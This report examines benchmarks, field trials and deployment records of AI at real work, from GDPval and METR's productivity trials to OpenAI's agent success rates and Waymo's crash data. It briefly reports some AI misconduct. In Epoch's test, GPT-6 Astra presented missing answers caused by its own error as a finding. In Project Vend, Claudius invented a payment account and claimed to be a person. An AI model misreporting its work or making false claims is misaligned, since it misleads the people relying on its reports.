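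The gap between the top GDPval and RLI scores grew from 45 percentage points in 2025 to 70 in February 2026. With Fable 5's RLI result, it is still at least 58 points, even if GDPval's top score has not risen since February. The ratio between the scores has fallen, from 19 in 2025 to at most about six now. The ratio better reflects what has changed, because RLI scores can now be used to distinguish models, which was hardly possible in 2025, when they were close to zero.

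### Work from inside one organisation

Neither benchmark requires an AI to ask a client what they meant, learn a company's habits or revise its work after feedback. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval's requests, performance fell. A high score on either benchmark would therefore be evidence that AI can do well-specified parts of a job, but not that it can take over the job.

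Epoch AI tried to include more of the surrounding work by testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but that a manager would have rejected or revised every product.

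One failure shows why an average of 65% can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Even if the rest of the report were competent, a reader who trusted it would be worse off than with no report at all.

Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and staff had begun to automate it. The test therefore covers work that AI can't yet do, and its scores will tend to understate how much of Epoch AI's work can be automated. Employees might not meet every criterion either.

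Researchers also disagree about which work to test. GDPval chooses its fields by their share of GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks are not worth the price of a leading model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. This is a sensible way to track the most expensive models. GDPval's approach is better for estimating how much of the economy's office work AI could do, since it doesn't leave out a field merely because AI is unlikely to be profitable there.

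### A shop run by Claude

Running a business, unlike completing a freelance project, involves dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in early 2025 in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose products, buy them from wholesalers, set prices and deal with customers. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to make a profit and to avoid bankruptcy by keeping its balance above zero. The model could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the company's messaging system.

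Claudius lost money. Anthropic's employees talked it into giving discounts and stocking tungsten cubes, which had no obvious use in an office and which it sold at a substantial loss. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that Claudius repeatedly set the wrong prices and invented an account for customers to pay into. On 1 April it insisted that it was a person in a blue blazer who could deliver orders by hand, and it sent the office's security staff many alarmed messages.

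Most of these mistakes did not come from failing at a difficult calculation. Claudius could find suppliers and answer requests, but it gave in to people who wanted a bargain and did not reliably learn from the resulting losses. A test of separate questions would be unlikely to reveal this, because one discount is not enough to ruin a shop.

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4. It gave Claudius software to track customers and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as the business's chief executive, which set business goals and approved strategies. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

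The Decoder notes that the agents showed deep flaws in their autonomy on the way to profit. The profits are evidence that a newer model can keep a small shop going with better software, a fixed chain of command and people to help. But Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, so the profits don't show how much the newer model contributed. The companies could have tested this by running the old and new models in separate shops with the same new tools.

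Project Vend showed that several kinds of mistake happen under realistic conditions, but a single shop can't establish how often they would happen elsewhere. Anthropic's staff knew that the shopkeeper was an AI, and some enjoyed trying to trick it, so they were harder customers than most shops have. They were also curious, well paid and a short walk away, which made other parts of the job easier. Andon Labs has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which some models build up substantial wealth over a simulated year. Researchers can repeat a simulation hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, but simulated customers may not make unusual requests, such as asking for a tungsten cube.

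### When a tool that usually fails still saves time

An AI that can't replace a worker may still make the worker faster. Suppose a professional lets the AI try a seven-hour task, spends an hour checking the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. If the AI's work is usable with probability p, the expected time in hours is

1 + (1 − p) × 7

If p is 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1's score on GDPval, the expected time is about 4.7 hours, a saving of one third. The professional saves time whenever p is more than one in seven. On a 29-hour project with an hour of checking, Fable 5's rate of 15.8% would save about three and a half hours, while the 2025 rate of 2.5% would waste about a quarter of an hour.

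Patwardhan and colleagues found potential savings with a similar calculation, but it rests on generous assumptions. A piece of work that wins a blind comparison may still be unusable, and the person checking it has to notice when it is. Writing the request also takes time. A worker who overestimates p will keep trying the AI on tasks where it adds more time than it saves, so measuring the effect requires timing the work and using a comparison group.

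### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, and the programmers recorded how long it took. On average the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Bowley (2026) recalls in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the programmers nevertheless believed AI had sped them up.

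The result was strong evidence that AI does not always speed up experts, but it applied only to people using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results of both trials.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
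| Second trial, original programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because the programmers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

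Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9.6 hours each and the other two to one hour each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to about 79, a saving of 21%. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 4%.

The trial had other problems. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they didn't know how many hours to record. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away programmers who would have accepted working without AI at the higher rate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". METR believes AI was speeding up programmers by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

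Surveys don't need a comparison group working without AI. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical of these figures, with good reason given the results of the first trial. It also distinguishes between the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. For example, a programmer might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20. That is a 20-fold speed-up, but the value gained may be small if the dashboard was never worth building by hand.

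### A newer model on one fixed task

METR's latest pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task so that nobody could withhold tasks that suit AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training. Each participant had help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

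This figure compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 already sped up this kind of work, the total effect of Fable 5 would be larger than 1.8. The pilot also covers only a single, verifiable task.

A large saving in time can come with only a small improvement in the result, because people usually make the easy gains first and then progress slows. Suppose the group with Opus 4.6 cut the program's running time by 60% in eight hours, and the group with Fable 5 reached 60% after 4.4 hours but only 63% after eight. The group with Fable 5 would have reached the 60% cut 1.8 times as fast, but an employer who gave both groups the full eight hours would get only a slightly faster program from it.

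A study of ordinary programming work found little benefit from a better model. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks programmers who had been using it had to return to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as a natural experiment. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, reports that projects accepted these programmers' changes at nearly the same rate as before. Five model upgrades in 2026 did not reliably raise that rate.

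The two findings can both be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so the programmers lost less when they switched. Much of their work may also have been easy enough for either model, or may have had to wait for a colleague's review. And counting accepted changes gives a one-line correction the same weight as a major new feature, so the count could stay level while the work got harder. Hua did find that adopting a coding agent raised the number of accepted changes far more than moving to a better one. But people who choose to adopt an agent may differ from those who don't, so that comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

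## Records from systems in use

Once people use an AI system every day, its operator collects far more evidence than a trial could. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives more than half a million rides a week, and OpenAI's researchers use its coding agents for real work throughout the day. This work has not been simplified for a test, so it includes ordinary difficulties such as vague requests and closed roads. There are also enough attempts to reveal failures that happen only once in thousands.

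Users choose which tasks to give to an AI system, so two companies' records rarely cover the same work, and neither covers the tasks people kept for themselves. Each company also decides how much of its record to publish.

### How OpenAI counts its agents' successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

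A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company first measured success. It used records of tasks that its research staff had given coding agents, which covered most of that use. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

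An AI judge can be too generous. The Center for AI Safety found that its judge passed nearly three times as many freelance projects as human evaluators did. Leaving out unclear outcomes can distort a success rate just as much. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 30 have no clear outcome, and 32 of the other 70 succeed. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 32% to 62%. The unclear cases probably include many of the open-ended tasks, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis is good.

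Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The average over the two depends on how much of each people give the agents. The same agents would average 52% on an equal mix and 68% on a mix with four monitoring tasks for every coding task. The coding tasks may also have been longer, which could explain some of the difference between the two rates.

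An agent that doesn't finish a task alone may still do most of the work. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The success rate for that period including those tasks is therefore more than double the unaided rate. A count of interventions doesn't show which ones prevented a failure and which only saved the agent time.

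In the same report, OpenAI defined its "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim that such a system exists concerns what is possible, so it can be true even if agents fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone.

### Which tasks people hand over

Suppose researchers give an agent 50 easy tasks and it completes 40 (80%). A better agent completes 45 of the same tasks, so the researchers also give it 50 harder tasks of the same length, and it completes 20. Its success rate across all 100 tasks is 65%, although it is better than the old agent at the easy tasks and can do many of the hard ones.

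An agent's success rate can also rise without any change in the agent, if researchers learn what it does badly and stop assigning those tasks. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so the figures do not isolate a change in capability.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that users of Codex, the company's coding tool, moved from short interactions to longer and harder tasks as the tool improved. In May 2026, more than 70% of users asked it to do something that would take a person over an hour. If OpenAI's researchers also moved to harder tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved.

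How much people use a system is also evidence of its value. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. People would be unlikely to say this about a tool that wasted their time. Still, the researchers don't pay for the agents, and METR's first trial found that programmers can believe a tool is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

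Outsiders can check little of this, because the records stay inside the company. One exception is Codex's code, which is public. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of Codex's 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimate for one contributor's daily work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of active days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

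### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam uses the companies' internal data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compares them with horizons for tasks inside the companies. For models of the same capability, the benchmark-based horizon at 80% success is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

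His ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with six to seven hours for the corresponding benchmark-based horizons.

The two October success rates and METR's S-shaped curve are enough for a rough check of the OpenAI figure. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours on a logarithmic scale, and the middle of the next band is twice that. The odds of success are 46 to 54, or 0.85, in the shorter band and 35 to 65, or 0.54, in the longer one. Halving a task's length therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. Reaching those odds from the middle of the shorter band takes about 3.4 halvings, which brings the task length down to 16 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for March.

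| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

So Naam's 12 minutes is a reasonable estimate of the 80% horizon, but that horizon lies far outside the range of these data. If the two October rates were 48% and 33%, the same method would give 34 minutes, and if they were 44% and 37%, it would give less than 4 minutes. The 50% horizon would vary much less, from 2.6 hours in the first case to 1.6 hours in the second.

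The choice of level also affects how fast progress looks. Naam points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict, and the rough check is consistent with this. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but still fast.

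Naam's second comparison gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, using a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. That horizon looks too long for 80% success, because Kinniment and colleagues measured at most 27 hours for public models at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is usually several times shorter than its 50% horizon. Comparing the two 50% figures, 27 hours and 2.2 hours, gives a ratio of about 12, which is still large and doesn't depend on the index or on a long extrapolation.

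Naam records three objections to his argument. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, since many of its benchmarks have little to do with AI research and its scores have to be converted into hours. Using the wrong measure could explain some of the 33-fold ratio but none of the 12-fold one.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case their records would be weak evidence about the best AI. Matching the models partly answers this, because it compares each company's internal results with benchmark results at the same level. It can't show what happens inside Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. There is some reason to expect a difference. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security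 Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although it found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The remaining objection is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Benchmark makers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system or to make a bad idea work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each band were impossible, agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible ones, and the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes instead of 16. That would still leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

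Two differences in measurement probably explain more. First, METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code and would finish many tasks sooner, so an hour in OpenAI's records may represent more work than an hour on METR's scale. Second, when a researcher gives an agent a hint, the task no longer counts as an unaided success, even if the agent would have finished without it, and nobody interrupts an agent during a benchmark run.

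Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of real task an agent can finish alone. But the 33-fold figure is too uncertain to use to correct benchmark horizons, and the internal records do not show that AI has stopped improving at real work.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's record is easier to interpret than OpenAI's because a crash is easier to recognise than successful research, and because Waymo must report crashes to federal safety authorities. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's results for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

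Waymo said its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Since that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes, and Waymo's cars must have had about 185. With that many crashes, chance alone would move the reduction only between about 79% and 84%. The cars have therefore driven enough miles to support this claim, and any serious doubt has to be about the comparison with human drivers.

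CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of fault. Using the same areas matters because city streets have more crashes per mile than country roads. Ignoring fault avoids arguments about blame, but even a perfect driver would have some crashes counted against it because other people would still run into it.

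An operator could make its record look better in such a comparison by leaving out cities where it had done poorly. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View because its cars had driven too few miles there, but including them would have made its record look slightly better. The cars had no reported crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, neither of which injured anyone.

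The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, ran an independent study covering about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reported, perhaps because the study covered different miles and crashes, but it supports the conclusion that the cars crash much less often than human drivers.

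The record covers only the conditions in which Waymo chose to operate. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Remote staff can also help a car that runs into difficulty. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous. The 82% therefore reflects the safety of the whole service, including its maps and staff, and a car without them might do worse.

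### Why deaths need so many more miles

Fatal crashes are much rarer than injuries, so their rate takes far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. They calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

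Waymo has now driven almost that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the crash still counts in a comparison that ignores fault. A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and each further death raises it again. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June, so at that pace the remaining 165 million would take about ten months.

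The average American death rate is also an imperfect standard for Waymo, because it includes deaths involving drunk drivers and deaths on country roads and motorways. The death rate for sober, attentive drivers on the same streets would be a stricter standard, but it would be lower, so the comparison would require even more miles.

Reimer points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. If an update introduced a new fault, hundreds of millions of earlier miles would not reveal it. Waiting for 275 million miles after every update would be impractical, so regulators also have to use simulations, closed-track tests and reports of near misses.

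### The freeway ban

Near misses led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and imposed the ban. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

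Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, so a count of crashes would not include these events. The 82% figure is also weak evidence that Waymo's freeway driving is safe, because Waymo compares itself with human crash rates on surface streets. It did not begin offering passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025.

Even if the comparison had covered freeways, a good average could hide a serious weakness. Waymo's cars had 185 injury crashes in about 270 million miles, or roughly 0.7 per million miles, against 3.8 for human drivers. Suppose that one mile in every 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and that Waymo's cars are 1,000 times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. Per mile, they would be about 180 times as dangerous in a closure as the average human driver is overall. Yet the closures would add only 1% to Waymo's total injury crashes and reduce its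 advantage over human drivers by about 0.2 percentage points.

People also fail in unusual situations, but more independently of one another. One driver may misread a row of cones while the next notices the mistake and stops. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse others, as the three cars in the same closure suggest. A fleet can therefore have few crashes in most weeks and then several at once when something unfamiliar happens.

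Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and to changes by Waymo, which gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The Department of Motor Vehicles found that the cars still entered construction zones after these changes. It will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Counting how many closures the cars met and how many they handled correctly would help show this, while another 100 million miles on open roads would add little.

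The ban and the safety record are compatible. The evidence so far suggests that, in the cities Waymo serves, a passenger is much less likely to be hurt in a Waymo than in a car with a typical human driver. That does not mean the cars can handle every road a typical driver can.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

OpenAI's agents, too, do much better on some kinds of work than on others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

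METR's tests of judgment, in which AI-designed experiments did poorly, support the claim that a gap exists. OpenAI's September report provides weaker evidence for it. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents for every kind of research activity between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. This evidence is weaker because the researchers may have kept the planning for themselves even if agents could do it well.

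Commenting on Anthropic's measurements of its own automation, Narayanan gave a reason to expect the gap to last. He predicts that people will give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task and keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He cites programming as a precedent, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. By his account they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited.

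There is also a good case that the gap is closing. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score, and the share of freelance projects that AI could complete to a client's standard rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers needed done. Narayanan himself accepts that research agents might soon overcome the weaknesses in creativity and judgment that his group found.

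AI can improve quickly at open-ended work while the gap between its performance on open-ended and checkable work still grows. At recent rates, METR's horizons would grow tenfold in a year and OpenAI's internal 50% horizon about fivefold, so the ratio between them would double. This makes a growing gap plausible but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI's tasks include plenty of checkable work, and changes in what researchers delegate could account for the difference in pace.

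To settle the question, researchers could fix a set of open-ended tasks, have experts compare human and AI work on them blind, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. The set would have to stay fixed because once someone finds a reliable way to grade a task, developers can train on it and it counts as verifiable instead of open-ended. The remaining open-ended tasks are then the hardest to specify, so AI could keep doing badly at "open-ended work" while taking over more and more of what people used to mean by the term.
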